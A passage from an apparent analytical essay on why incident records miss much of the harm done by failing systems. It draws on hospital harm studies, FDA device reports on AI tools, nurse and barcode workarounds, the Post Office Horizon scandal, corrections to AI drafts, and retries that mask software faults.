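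Habit also affects what staff report. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the earlier of HHS OIG's two checks, found that staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. Hospitals' safety work often focuses on falls. A fall is also easier to notice than an infection, which develops over days, because it happens at one moment and either has witnesses or leaves a patient on the floor.

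Good reporting in one setting doesn't guarantee good reporting in another. HHS OIG's overview of its work, *Adverse Events*, lists a 2025 study in which nursing homes failed to report 43 per cent of the falls that put residents in hospital with major injuries.

### How few events reach a regulator

Public statistics usually come from what hospitals report to outside agencies, not from their own logs. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) therefore tracks how many of the 94 captured events hospitals reported to states and to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

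| Stage | Events | Share of the 266 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events on which hospitals answered | 266 | 100% |
| Captured by the hospital | 94 | 35% |
| Captured, and reportable to CMS or a state | 15 | 6% |
| Reported as required | 5 | 2% |

Hospitals also voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 captured events. So at most 12 of the 266 events, or under 5 per cent, reached an outside body. This count leaves out reports to patient safety organisations, which the law keeps confidential. HHS OIG counted an event as unreported if the hospital didn't know whether it had reported it.

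Hospitals were required to report nine infections to CMS and reported four. They were required to report eight events to states and reported one. Two events had to be reported to both. The seven they didn't report to states included two cases of permanent harm and two deaths. One of the patients who died had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and hospital staff could not confirm whether they had told the state.

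Some of these omissions resulted from misunderstandings. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it. The reviewing doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

Hospitals submitted 5 of 15 required reports, but 15 is too small a sample for a precise compliance rate. Most events drop out earlier, when the hospital fails to capture them or the rules don't require a report. Even if every hospital had fully obeyed the rules for the events it captured, regulators would have received only 15 required reports, covering 6 per cent of the harm. Many states require reports only of a short list of grave events. Medicare's two lists of hospital-acquired conditions, which it uses to reduce payments, covered only 5 and 2 per cent of the 299 events.

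HHS OIG found an even smaller share in its 2012 study of state reporting. States required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 harm events, and hospitals reported 3. The hospitals' own incident systems had never identified most of the other 32, so HHS OIG concluded that hospitals were more often unaware of events than hiding them.

### What limits the comparison with 2012

The 2012 check of hospitals' own records looked at patients discharged in October 2008. Hospitals responded about 293 events, of which they had captured 40 (14 per cent) and missed the other 86 per cent. HHS OIG says the fall in the share of events missed, from 86 to 49 per cent, suggests improvement.

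Those two figures make the change look larger than it was, because the later study put 16 per cent of events in a separate "unclear" category. The share of events captured is a fairer comparison, and it rose from 14 to 35 per cent.

Even that comparison mixes different kinds of record. The earlier study covered incident reporting systems, including special ones for infections and drug errors, while the later study also included other forms of surveillance. According to Fierce Healthcare, reviews of medical records flagged 54 per cent of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 per cent. Hospitals may have become better at finding harm without staff reporting any more of it.

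Two other differences may have had the opposite effect. Hospitals had to look back about five years in the later study, compared with about two in the earlier one, so they may have lost track of more events. Medicare patients also had more chronic illness in 2018 than in 2008, which may have made harm harder to distinguish from disease. Hospitals have probably improved, but the two studies can't show by how much.

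### What parents noticed

The 299 events are also an estimate, because doctors who review a file can find only what someone wrote in it or what a test result shows. Another way to find these events is to ask patients and their families, which is especially important because hospitals had told patients about only a third of the harm that HHS OIG traced.

Khan, Coffey and colleagues (2017), in *Families as Partners in Hospital Error and Adverse Event Surveillance*, tested this at four American children's hospitals. Research nurses and doctors reviewed the records of 989 children every day, read the hospitals' incident reports and asked clinicians about errors. Research assistants also interviewed 717 parents and other carers once a week and before the child went home. An interview took three to five minutes if the parent had no concerns. Pairs of doctors then judged every suspected event without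 relying on the parent's view of what had gone wrong.

A quarter of the parents reported a total of 255 incidents. About half concerned safety, and most of the rest were complaints about quality, such as an unpleasant conversation with a doctor. The reviewing doctors confirmed 39 errors and 33 cases of harm from care on the wards under study; 22 events counted as both. The hospitals' incident reports contained 1 of the 39 errors and 2 of the 33 cases of harm.

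Only three of the hospitals supplied incident reports, so the fairest comparison uses those three. Parents there reported errors at 5.0 times the rate in the incident reports (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 13.0) and harm at 2.9 times the rate (1.2 to 6.7). Parents clearly reported more of both, but how much more is very uncertain.

When the researchers asked clinicians directly, the clinicians reported 12.8 errors per 1,000 patient-days, against 10.0 from parents. Chance could explain the difference, so parents weren't simply more observant than staff. Doctors and nurses evidently knew about many errors that never entered an incident report. Asking people a short question at regular times seems to uncover much more than waiting for them to fill in a form.

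Parents were also the only source for 19 of the 179 errors that the study found by all methods, and for 8 of the 113 cases of harm. One mother found her baby, who had just returned from intensive care, vomiting and choking with a swaddling wrap around the baby's neck. The mother was acting as an informal backstop, and the study would have missed the event if nobody had interviewed her.

Events missing from the medical file are probably missing from the incident log too. Counting them would raise the number of harmful events in the HHS OIG benchmark but not the number captured, so the true capture rate may be lower than 35 per cent. But family reports can't replace a review of the files, since parents reported only 22 per cent of the known errors.

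Two related studies suggest how the method of asking parents about incidents affects their answers. In *Parent-reported errors and adverse events in hospitalized children* (Khan, Furtak and Melvin, 2016), just under 10 per cent of parents reported an incident, and reviewers confirmed 62 per cent of the reported incidents as medical errors. *A coproduced family reporting intervention to improve safety surveillance and reduce disparities* (Khan, Baird and Mauskar, 2024) replaced a paper survey with a mobile app for parents of children with complex conditions. Parents with less education reported more after the change, but the overall reporting rate stayed the same, so a stable total can hide a shift in who reports.

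Legal claims offer another check. *Patient safety in primary care* cites work by Öhrn and colleagues on 113 Swedish malpractice claims over a death or serious injury. The patients or their families had sought compensation, so informal help had not settled these cases, yet medical officers had reported only 20 per cent of them to the national health board.

### The duty to report device problems

Medical devices have their own reporting system, and some devices contain AI in the strict sense. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, or 5 if the public needs protection from an unreasonable risk of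 substantial harm. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2026), in *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, state that manufacturers submitted 96.5 per cent of MAUDE reports and healthcare facilities about 0.5 per cent. A manufacturer can report only the faults it learns about, and it may never hear of one that a nurse works around without telling anyone.

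Mishali and colleagues say that under-reporting of device problems is well documented worldwide, but they do not estimate its size. MAUDE also lacks a reliable measure of exposure, so nobody can turn its counts into a failure rate.

The proportions of injuries and malfunctions in device reports also differ between countries. In Israel, injuries made up about 89 per cent of the adverse events reported in 2024, and malfunctions under 9 per cent. In the US database MAUDE as a whole, malfunctions make up about 65 per cent. Device failures are unlikely to be so much more dangerous in Israel. Mishali and colleagues suggest that Israeli officials may class temporary harm as injury, and that faults that hurt nobody may go unreported there.

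### 943 reports on AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) collected the MAUDE reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. The data contain 823 devices and 943 reports, an average of just over one report per device.

The reports are also very unevenly spread. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of them, against about 85 per cent for devices without AI. Their table doesn't support the 98 per cent figure. It groups the reports by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device, and the four largest codes account for 776 reports, or 82 per cent. Even on the lower figure, hundreds of AI devices have few reports or none.

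The two largest codes make up 63 per cent. One covers a laboratory system that identifies bacteria and other microbes, with 319 reports, mostly of misidentified organisms. The other covers a home blood glucose monitor made by DarioHealth, with 275 reports, mainly of incorrect readings. These products may have more reports because people use them more often than other devices, or because their manufacturers are unusually diligent about reporting, so they aren't necessarily the worst. A device with no reports could be safe, rarely used or poorly monitored.

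Many reports lack the details an investigator would need:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Location matters especially for AI, because a model may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients or equipment. Manufacturers sometimes cannot get the missing details. DarioHealth noted in one report that the user had refused to help its staff troubleshoot, and in another that the user had not answered repeated messages.

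Only two of the 943 reports are classed as deaths, and both concern users of the DarioHealth monitor. In one case, the user's spouse told the company that the death had nothing to do with the device. In the other, the user had many health problems, and there was no indication that the device had played a part. A count by category would therefore include two deaths that the descriptions don't attribute to the device. AI devices may still have caused deaths that are missing from the database, since it would contain a death only if somebody had suspected the device.

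The FDA lets manufacturers of some devices, including most AI devices, bundle certain malfunctions into summary reports, so the number of reports isn't the number of faults either.

### Why drift, bias and missed findings do not look like malfunctions

Malfunctions make up 91 per cent of the AI device reports, compared with 77 per cent of reports for other devices. The FDA designed its categories for hardware that can break, such as stents and hip implants. Babic and colleagues argue that typical AI failures fit these categories poorly.

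Drift is a decline in a device's performance after it goes into use, caused by changes in the patients or their circumstances. Suppose an AI tool flags 90 per cent of the tumours on chest scans, as its manufacturer promised. The hospital then begins to treat a different mix of patients, and the tool flags only 85 per cent. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, it now misses 150 instead of 100. Any one of these misses could also have happened when the tool was performing as promised, so a doctor who looks at one scan has no malfunction to report. The extra 50 become visible only when somebody compares many results with the patients' later diagnoses.

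An average can hide bias in a similar way. If the tool finds 92 per cent of tumours in a group of 900 patients and 70 per cent in a minority of 100, its overall rate is 89.8 per cent. The tool seems to the hospital to work almost exactly as advertised, although it misses tumours nearly four times as often in the minority.

A missed finding also produces no event at the time. The software reports a clear scan, the patient goes home, and the illness may be discovered months later at another hospital, where the doctors don't know that software read the first scan. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who received a negative result from a heart analysis in 2019 and later had serious chest pain and a CT scan. They use the case to show how poorly the available categories can fit what happened.

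If a radiologist spots a tumour that the software missed, the patient gets treatment and the miss does no harm. The radiologist is usually a designed safeguard, but unless the hospital logs the disagreement, the failure goes unrecorded, just as it would if a relative had corrected it. By contrast, the laboratory and glucose reports concern outputs that users can compare with another test. MAUDE seems to contain mainly AI failures that someone could immediately recognise as faults.

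### Recalls without reports

A recall gives a rough outside check on MAUDE because it means somebody found a problem serious enough to act on. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. The team searched for each device in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries.

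| Where the team found a problem | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Both | 16 | 8 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

MAUDE contained a report on 14 of the 43 recalled devices, or 33 per cent. For 22 of the 43, just over half, the team found nothing in either source, so someone relying on these databases would have had no warning about them.

This 33 per cent counts devices rather than harm events, so it is not a true capture rate. A manufacturer may recall a product after finding a fault in its own tests, before there is any harm to report. The team also matched devices by name, which can miss reports where the name is spelled differently, and some reports may date from after the recall.

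The databases are still useful. Manufacturers had recalled 27 per cent of the devices with a report or notice, compared with 2.7 per cent of those without. A report is therefore a reason to look more closely at a device, but the absence of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe.

Problems with how people used a device were the most common kind, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled products. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6 per cent of those with one. There were too few recalls for the statistical model to show that the type of evidence made a difference. Ren and colleagues call for a single surveillance system to combine the scattered reports.

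### What carries over to AI

The HHS OIG studies show that records can miss half of all harm even under favourable conditions. American hospitals must track patient harm to take part in Medicare. They train staff to report it and keep a file on every patient. Most companies that deploy AI have weaker duties and less information about what happens to the people affected, so their records are unlikely to be much more complete. However, the 35 per cent figure was measured in hospitals in 2018 and can't be assumed to hold for a chatbot or a benefits system.

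The explanation for the gap carries over less well. Hospitals attributed most of the misses to narrow definitions, customary practice and the difficulty of separating harm from disease. Only the 2012 study has a category that comes close to absorption. Administrators said staff had not reported 11 per cent of all events because the event caused little harm or somebody had reduced the harm. That is about one in eight of the unreported events, and it overstates the role of informal help because it includes trivial harm and harm that doctors treated routinely.

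Reviewing files is a poor way to find absorption, so the results don't show that it is rare in hospitals. When a nurse corrects a wrong dose in time, the failure is missing from both the incident log and the benchmark, and the capture rate stays the same however often this happens. Finding such cases requires watching the staff or asking them.

HHS OIG followed patients for 30 days after they left hospital and estimated what the harm had cost Medicare. Its estimates also leave out the cost to families, although it noted that some patients would not fully recover and that they and their caregivers would lose wages.

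This method can work for AI wherever records continue after the failure. A benefits agency that reviews a random sample of its decisions could check whether each wrong one appears in its error log. A chatbot company can do only part of this. With suitable protection for users' privacy, reviewers could identify bad answers in a random sample of conversations, and the company would learn what share of failures its incident log contains. But the conversation usually ends before anyone knows what the user did next, so the company would have to contact users to learn about harm.

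Anyone checking incident reports against an independent review should also ask why each missing event went unreported. They should record "it did little harm" separately from "someone had already fixed it", two reasons that the 2012 study combined. People who give the second reason can then say who fixed the problem and how much time or effort it took.

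## Finding the workarounds of staff and users

Staff often work around failures themselves. Suppose a delivery company's software sends a driver down a street that has been closed for a month. The driver phones a colleague, takes another road and arrives four minutes late. Reporting the bad route would take longer than the detour did, and the driver has nothing to gain from it once the parcel is delivered. The company's records show a completed delivery, and the software will send another driver down the same street the next day.

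Most workarounds go unrecorded because they restore the right result in a few minutes, and the person who lost that time sees no reason to report anything.

### What nurses do when something goes wrong

The classic evidence comes from a study of hospital nurses, *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003). Observers followed 26 nurses at nine American hospitals for 239 hours and saw 194 failures, about one every 75 minutes. Of these, 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for a procedure she didn't need. The other 166 were problems that interrupted the nurse's work, such as missing supplies, medicines or information. The study examines how staff respond to failures of any kind and does not involve AI.

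For 93 per cent of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another ward's supply. Her patients had clean beds, but the other ward was now short, and the laundry service never learned that it had sent too little. Nurses also drew someone's attention to the problem in only 7 per cent of cases, even though a single remark to the department responsible was enough to count.

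Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to such failures. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that this cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year at the wages of the time. Some failures also affected patients. One spent an extra night in intensive care because a medicine needed before a procedure arrived too late.

In interviews, most of the nurses said they found it satisfying to solve a problem by themselves, and 70 per cent believed their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone. Asking for help could make them look incompetent. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reports that the most experienced nurses were especially quick at solving problems. A ward with a skilled team may therefore produce the fewest signs that its equipment or suppliers are failing.

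The 7 per cent reporting rate cannot be generalised to all hospitals, because the researchers chose eight of the nine hospitals for their good nursing and did a third of their observation in the ninth. But if nurses at well-regarded hospitals seldom mention the problems they solve, there is little reason to expect overworked staff elsewhere to mention theirs more often.

### Barcode scanners and records that look correct

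Some workarounds create a false record as well as leaving a failure unreported. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines a rule-based safety system, not AI. Before giving a medicine, the nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband. The software compares both with the doctor's order and raises an alert if they don't match. The nurse can override the alert, or give the medicine without a scan, by entering a reason.

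The team studied five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed the software's logs. They found 15 types of workaround with 31 probable causes, including flat batteries, chewed wristbands, carts too large for patients' rooms, and barcodes covered by labels reminding staff to scan them.

The table gives four of the workarounds, with the record each would normally leave:

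| What the nurse does | What the record shows | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a spare copy of the wristband barcode, kept on a doorjamb or belt ring | Patient's identity confirmed | Medicine goes to the wrong patient |
| Scans one package several times instead of scanning each package | Full dose confirmed | One package holds a different drug or strength |
| Records a medicine as given before the patient has swallowed it | Medicine given | Patient refuses it or never takes it |
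| Leaves the cart in the corridor and takes only the scanner to the bed | Both barcodes scanned, with an alert on a screen outside the room | Nurse doesn't see a warning about the wrong patient |

Overrides do appear in the log. In December 2005, nurses at four of the hospitals overrode the check for 31,772 of 307,698 medicines, or 10.3 per cent, and the check on the patient's identity in 4.2 per cent of cases. But for 24,620 of the medicines, over three-quarters of those overrides, the log records only that the barcode wouldn't scan, not whether the fault lay with the label, the scanner or something else. A manager would still have to go to the ward to learn what to repair.

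The log also misses some of the most dangerous workarounds. A nurse who scans a spare wristband barcode doesn't need to override anything, because the software registers a correct match. If a hospital's override rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the hospital may have bought better scanners, or its nurses may have put up more spare barcodes. Koppel and colleagues warn that their override figures don't measure how often workarounds happen.

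The study also didn't measure harm. The last column lists errors that each workaround makes possible, and the study can't show how many patients received a wrong drug as a result. The scanners also did a lot of good. Over a later 12-month period, 23,828 alerts at the four hospitals apparently led staff to change the medicine or the patient instead of overriding the warning.

Staff often reported these workarounds, hospital committees discussed them, and the manufacturers knew about many of them. A failure can therefore be common knowledge on a ward and still be missing from every count. Sometimes staff work around the reporting system itself. The research review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* includes a study of nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining them, much as narrow definitions of harm keep events out of hospitals' records.

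### The Post Office managers who paid for software faults

In the worst known case, the people who worked around a failure paid for it with their own money. Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in 1999. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which is ordinary software rather than AI. Bugs sometimes made a branch's accounts show losses that had never happened. The Post Office held the postmasters, who ran branches under contract, responsible for these losses and insisted that Horizon's figures were right.

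Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should hold £20,000 in cash, but the postmaster counts £18,000. She has taken nothing and can't find a mistake, so she puts in £2,000 of her own money and the accounts balance. The amounts are invented, but thousands of postmasters were in this position. Her payment removes the only sign of the fault in the branch's accounts. Anyone who checks them later sees a branch that balanced, or a postmaster who made good a loss and so seemed to admit it.

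The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that about 10,000 people are eligible for compensation, and expects the number to rise. It also estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon evidence. Some postmasters covered the false losses by borrowing from friends and relatives, remortgaging their homes or selling family jewellery. Martin Griffiths, a postmaster in Ellesmere Port, faced alleged losses of up to £102,000. His parents gave all their savings, about £62,000, towards the repayments, and he and his wife paid the rest. He took his own life in 2013. A former branch manager told the BBC that she and her parents had to sell their homes to pay off her debt.

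The inquiry's report describes individual cases as the people affected told them and doesn't rule on the details. The inquiry accepts that some shortfalls were real and resulted from mistakes by postmasters or their staff, but it has no doubt that in very many cases the Post Office made postmasters pay for losses that didn't exist. It also recommends compensation for close relatives who suffered serious harm of their own. That would put some of the people who absorbed the failures into an official count for the first time, about 25 years after the first branches began using Horizon.

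The faults also stayed hidden for so long because the Post Office had plenty of evidence of failure and refused to treat it as such. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the system was in use. Jacqueline McDonald, who later went to prison, made 256 calls to the helpdesk about transactions and balancing in the period before the audit that led to her suspension. According to the inquiry, a large number of postmasters who called the helpdesk said it made them feel that nobody else had the problem. Private payments made this easier to believe, because a postmaster who had quietly covered a loss couldn't see how many others had done the same.

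### How the Post Office argued from the number of known bugs

The dispute reached the High Court (2019) when more than 500 postmasters sued. The technical experts for both sides agreed that bugs had caused real discrepancies in branch accounts, but they disagreed about how much of the claimants' losses these bugs could explain. On this question, the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, used a statistical argument that defenders of other automated systems could easily repeat.

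In *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, the retired mathematician Jeremy Dawson sets out Worden's calculation. The Post Office had on average 13,560 branches, which produced about 3 million monthly accounts over Horizon's lifetime. Worden considered a typical bug that had occurred about 10 times and caused a loss of about £1,000 each time. The chance that it affected a particular branch in a particular month was about 10 in 3 million, or 1 in 300,000. For a claimant to have even a 1 in 10 chance of such a loss in a given month, Horizon would need about 30,000 different bugs of this kind. After refining the calculation, Worden put the number at 50,000. Nobody had found nearly that many, so he concluded that the claimants couldn't credibly blame bugs for their losses.

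The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, rejected this because the calculation applies to a branch picked at random, whereas the claimants had come forward because their accounts showed losses they couldn't explain. Dawson compares the argument to arguing in a murder trial that the defendant is almost certainly innocent because only 1 person in 100,000 is murdered each year.

An invented example shows how much the selection matters. Suppose that among the 3 million monthly accounts, bugs produced 3,000 false losses, and miscounted cash and theft by staff produced 7,000 real losses that the postmasters couldn't explain either. The chance that a bug affected a random monthly account is 1 in 1,000, but the chance that a bug caused a reported unexplained loss is 3,000 in 10,000, or 30 per cent. Someone deciding whether to believe a postmaster needs the second figure. It depends on how common the other causes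 are, which Worden's calculation leaves out.

Worden replied that the claimants had selected themselves years after their losses, and that this couldn't have caused Horizon to "rain bugs on them". Dawson answers that their coming forward can be evidence of bugs without having caused any. If someone looks at a tossed coin and reports heads, the report doesn't affect the coin, but it does change what a listener should believe about it. Coming forward means that the low average rate can't rule out a bug as the cause of a claimant's loss, but it doesn't prove that a bug caused any particular loss.

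Worden also proposed comparing the total effect of known bugs with the claimants' losses of about £18 million. He argued that if a set of bugs had cost far less than that, it could explain little of the losses. Fraser saw no reason for such a threshold. The claimants argued that many different bugs had affected their accounts over the years, some by only a few pounds at a time.

The number of known bugs was a weak starting point in any case. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists 29 entries. At least five had no effect on branch accounts, but Fraser found that one of the others had effects from 2000 to 2010. The claimants' expert described another that affected at least 62 branches and that postmasters couldn't have identified, because Horizon showed their accounts as balanced when they weren't. After the trial, Fujitsu disclosed more than 5,000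 further entries from its log of known errors. Many may have been harmless, but neither expert had been able to examine them for the trial.

Bugs become known when somebody investigates a discrepancy. If the operator makes its users pay for discrepancies instead, fewer are investigated and fewer bugs are found. It is then circular to cite the short list of known bugs as proof that users must be at fault.

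An auditor who suspects that users are paying for a system's mistakes can also look for unexplained surpluses, without waiting for any user to complain. When a postmaster pays £2,000 towards a loss that never happened, the Post Office ends up with a £2,000 surplus, which has to appear somewhere in its accounts. The claimants alleged that the Post Office kept unexplained surpluses in suspense accounts and transferred them to its profits after three years. According to a submission to the inquiry that Dawson quotes, it is unresolved whether these surpluses included money demanded from postmasters.

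### AI drafts that people correct

Many AI systems now write drafts that a person corrects before using them. Correcting these drafts is part of the person's normal work, so people notice it even less than a nurse's walk to fetch linen.

In a hypothetical hospital group, an AI scribe drafts 50,000 consultation notes a month. Clinicians find an error in 6 per cent of the drafts and spend three minutes correcting each one. That makes 3,000 failures and 150 hours of work a month, roughly one full-time job. Because the patients' files end up correct and nobody is harmed, the group records no incidents.

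The group requires clinicians to check each draft before signing it, so the check is a designed safeguard. The failures go unrecorded because the group keeps only the signed note. If it also kept the draft, software could compare the two and measure how much clinicians change. This would be better evidence than clinicians' estimates of how long they spend on corrections, since few people remember such small tasks accurately. It would also be better than a survey by the company that sells the scribe, which has an interest in the answer.

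But most edits don't correct errors. Suppose clinicians change 30,000 of the 50,000 drafts, often only to shorten a sentence. Counting every edit as a failure would give a failure rate of 60 per cent. To estimate how many edits fixed real errors, two clinicians could read a random sample of 500 edited notes and mark the changes that corrected a wrong or missing fact. If 50 of the notes contain such changes, the estimate is 10 per cent of 30,000, or 3,000 failures, with a margin of error of about 800.

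The three minutes also don't include the time spent looking for errors. If a clinician needs a minute to check each draft, checking all 50,000 takes 833 hours a month, more than five times as long as the corrections. The scribe may still be worth having, since if it saves five minutes of typing per note, it saves about 4,170 hours of typing a month, while checking and correcting take fewer than 1,000. Anyone reporting time saved should state whether the figure accounts for both checking and correction time.

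Edits reveal only the errors that people notice. If clinicians catch nine errors in ten, the 3,000 corrections imply about 330 more errors that remain in signed notes, where they can do damage. If corrections then fall to 1,500 a month, the scribe may have improved, or tired clinicians may have begun to sign without reading. If the scribe still makes as many errors as before, more than 1,800 a month now enter patients' files. The edit log looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking a sample of signed notes against recordings of the consultations, where patients have agreed to this.

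The same approach suits coding agents, AI systems that write and change software. A developer who dislikes an agent's change may undo it before saving, which usually leaves no lasting record. But if she saves the change and reverses it the next day, the project's version history shows both steps. A company can therefore compare what the agent wrote with what remains two weeks later. It should read a sample of the deleted code before counting the deletions as failures, because developers also delete good code when their plans change.

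### Four ways to find workarounds

The most direct method is to watch people work. Observers can see a spare barcode on a doorjamb, or a clerk typing a false date to get past an error message, without anyone having to report it. Watching is slow. Tucker and Edmondson's 239 hours of observation would take one full-time observer about six weeks. People also behave better when they are watched. Koppel and colleagues think that their presence, if it had any effect, made nurses follow the rules more closely. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a Dutch study of four hospitals, used disguised observation. This reduces the problem, but staff who find out may no longer welcome the researchers.

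Logs of edits and overrides should come after observation, because observation shows which entries are worth counting. The logs cover every shift and take little extra work once they exist. A short list of reasons helps if it separates causes that need different repairs. For example, "won't scan" would be more useful split into three options: damaged label, faulty scanner and barcode not in the system. The log should also record repeated patterns that look suspiciously convenient, such as one nurse scanning six patients' wristbands within a minute.

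The next things to look for are tools that people have made for themselves. A private spreadsheet that redoes calculations the official system should already have done suggests that somebody has stopped trusting the system. Notes taped to a monitor, saved blocks of text and tips in a team's group chat can suggest the same. These tools sometimes show when a problem began. If a payroll clerk has kept a list of wrong payments since March, the list may go back further than any official record and will probably include names and amounts.

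The last method is to ask what a new colleague must be told. Experienced staff can forget that a habit began as a workaround, and Koppel and colleagues note that observers may miss one that a hospital has come to regard as good practice. People can easily say no to "Do you use any workarounds?" If asked "What would you tell someone starting on Monday that isn't in the manual?", they might say that the scribe confuses two drugs with similar names, so clinicians should spell the names out. Investigators then know the failure as well as the remedy, and can use the logs to count how often the failure occurs.

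None of the methods is enough alone. In the barcode study, only observation revealed that nurses were leaving the cart and its warnings in the corridor. Another workaround, giving a medicine without checking for new orders, was found only when a team of staff went through the whole process and listed how each step could fail. All four methods also depend on how managers use the results. If a hospital disciplines the first nurse it catches with a spare barcode, the others will hide theirs.

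### Whether workarounds keep systems safe

Some safety researchers would object to treating workarounds as a symptom of failure. In their view, no designer can foresee every situation, and complicated systems stay safe because people adapt the rules to the situation they face. If nurses followed every procedure exactly, they would wake sleeping patients to scan their wristbands and delay urgent medicines while somebody looked for a charged battery. Koppel and colleagues accept part of this, writing that workarounds may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the tension between keeping to the rules and being a "good nurse" as inevitable.

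Tucker and Edmondson reply that a successful fix also removes the sign that something needs repair. The problem disappears for the moment, but its cause remains and the problem returns, so they call the ward's apparent balance illusory. Each fix takes time and energy that the nurse could have spent getting the cause removed, and over the years some nurses burn out and leave. When managers hear of no failures, Tucker and Edmondson think it is more likely that the managers are too rarely present or too unreceptive to hear of them than that none occurred.

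The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a person can both fix a problem and report it. One nurse in the study received a sleeping child from intensive care, still on a special bed that should have stayed there. When the unit asked for the bed, she returned it, then phoned the manager to explain the mistake so that it wouldn't happen again. The call probably took a minute or two, and it alerted the manager to a problem that needed correcting.

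Adaptation is therefore a good reason not to punish or ban workarounds, but they should still be counted. The objection to counting them is strongest where reporting takes longer than the fix, since a ten-minute form for every two-minute problem would take nurses away from patients. There, counting for one week each quarter may be enough. Staff also need to see that their reports lead to repairs. One nurse told the researchers that colleagues on her floor had stopped suggesting changes because nobody seemed to listen.

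## Counting repeated and abandoned attempts: software and customer service

The simplest workaround is to try again. Unlike a spare barcode or a private spreadsheet, retrying usually leaves a record, because most software logs every attempt. But operators often report only how many people eventually succeeded, and that number can be high even when the system fails often.

### How persistence flatters a success rate

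Suppose 1,000 people use a voice bot to book an appointment. Each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of failing, regardless of what happened before, and the bot allows three tries. If everyone keeps trying, 200 people fail at least once, 40 fail at least twice and 8 fail all three times. The operator can truthfully report that 99.2 per cent of callers succeeded, even though the 1,000 callers made 1,240 attempts.

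Now suppose that 30 per cent of people give up after each failure. Of the 200 who fail at first, 60 give up and 140 try again. Of those 140, 28 fail and about 8 give up, and about 4 of the remaining 20 fail a third time. In total, 72 people, or 7.2 per cent, end up without an appointment, which is nine times as many as before even though the bot is just as reliable.

An operator that drops abandoned calls from its figures would count 928 successes and 4 failures, a success rate of 99.6 per cent, which is higher than the rate when nobody gave up.

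Both calculations assume that failures strike at random. In practice the same people often fail every time, perhaps because the bot can't understand their accent or doesn't offer the kind of appointment they need. Suppose it always fails 100 of the 1,000 people, and fails the other 900 one time in nine. First attempts still fail 20 per cent of the time, but many more people go unserved:

| Share of people unserved after up to three tries | Everyone keeps trying | 30% give up after each failure |
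|---|---|---|
| Failures strike at random | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| Half of first failures hit people the bot can never serve | 10.1% | 13.3% |

Analysts can use the log of attempts to distinguish the two rows. When failures are random, second attempts fail 20 per cent of the time, just like first attempts. In the lower row, if everyone keeps trying, 56 per cent of second attempts and 91 per cent of third attempts fail. A short outage can also raise the failure rate of repeat attempts, because someone who tries again after ten seconds meets the same fault. Comparing attempts made several hours apart helps to rule out a short outage.

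### Gray failure and automatic retries

Software engineers met this problem long before chatbots. In 2017 Ryan Huang and colleagues described "gray failure", where part of a system is faulty but its monitoring tools report it as healthy. The fault affects users' programs but the failure detector misses it, a mismatch they called "differential observability". In *Gray Failure*, a talk about Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Li and Huang (2024) argue that major breakdowns in such systems tend to come from these subtle faults, because engineers can quickly repair or replace a part that stops completely.

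*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a server that answers every routine health check even though one of its processor cores is faulty and programs running on it become catastrophically slow. The check is easy to pass, but a user's request may need the broken part.

Automatic retries can hide such a fault even from users. If one of a service's ten servers fails every request, and the software retries each failed request once on a server chosen at random, only 1 request in 100 fails twice. Users notice an occasional delay, and a dashboard of completed requests shows 99 per cent success. The fault is obvious only in the first attempts, 10 per cent of which fail.

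Retries can also turn a brief fault into a lasting one. In another example from *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, a system that normally handles about 300 requests a second slows down, and the programs that use it stop waiting and try again. The retries double its load from 280 requests a second to 560, more than it can process, and the overload continues after the original cause has gone. An engineer who sees 560 requests a second might conclude that the service has become twice as popular.

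### Measuring uptime as each user meets it

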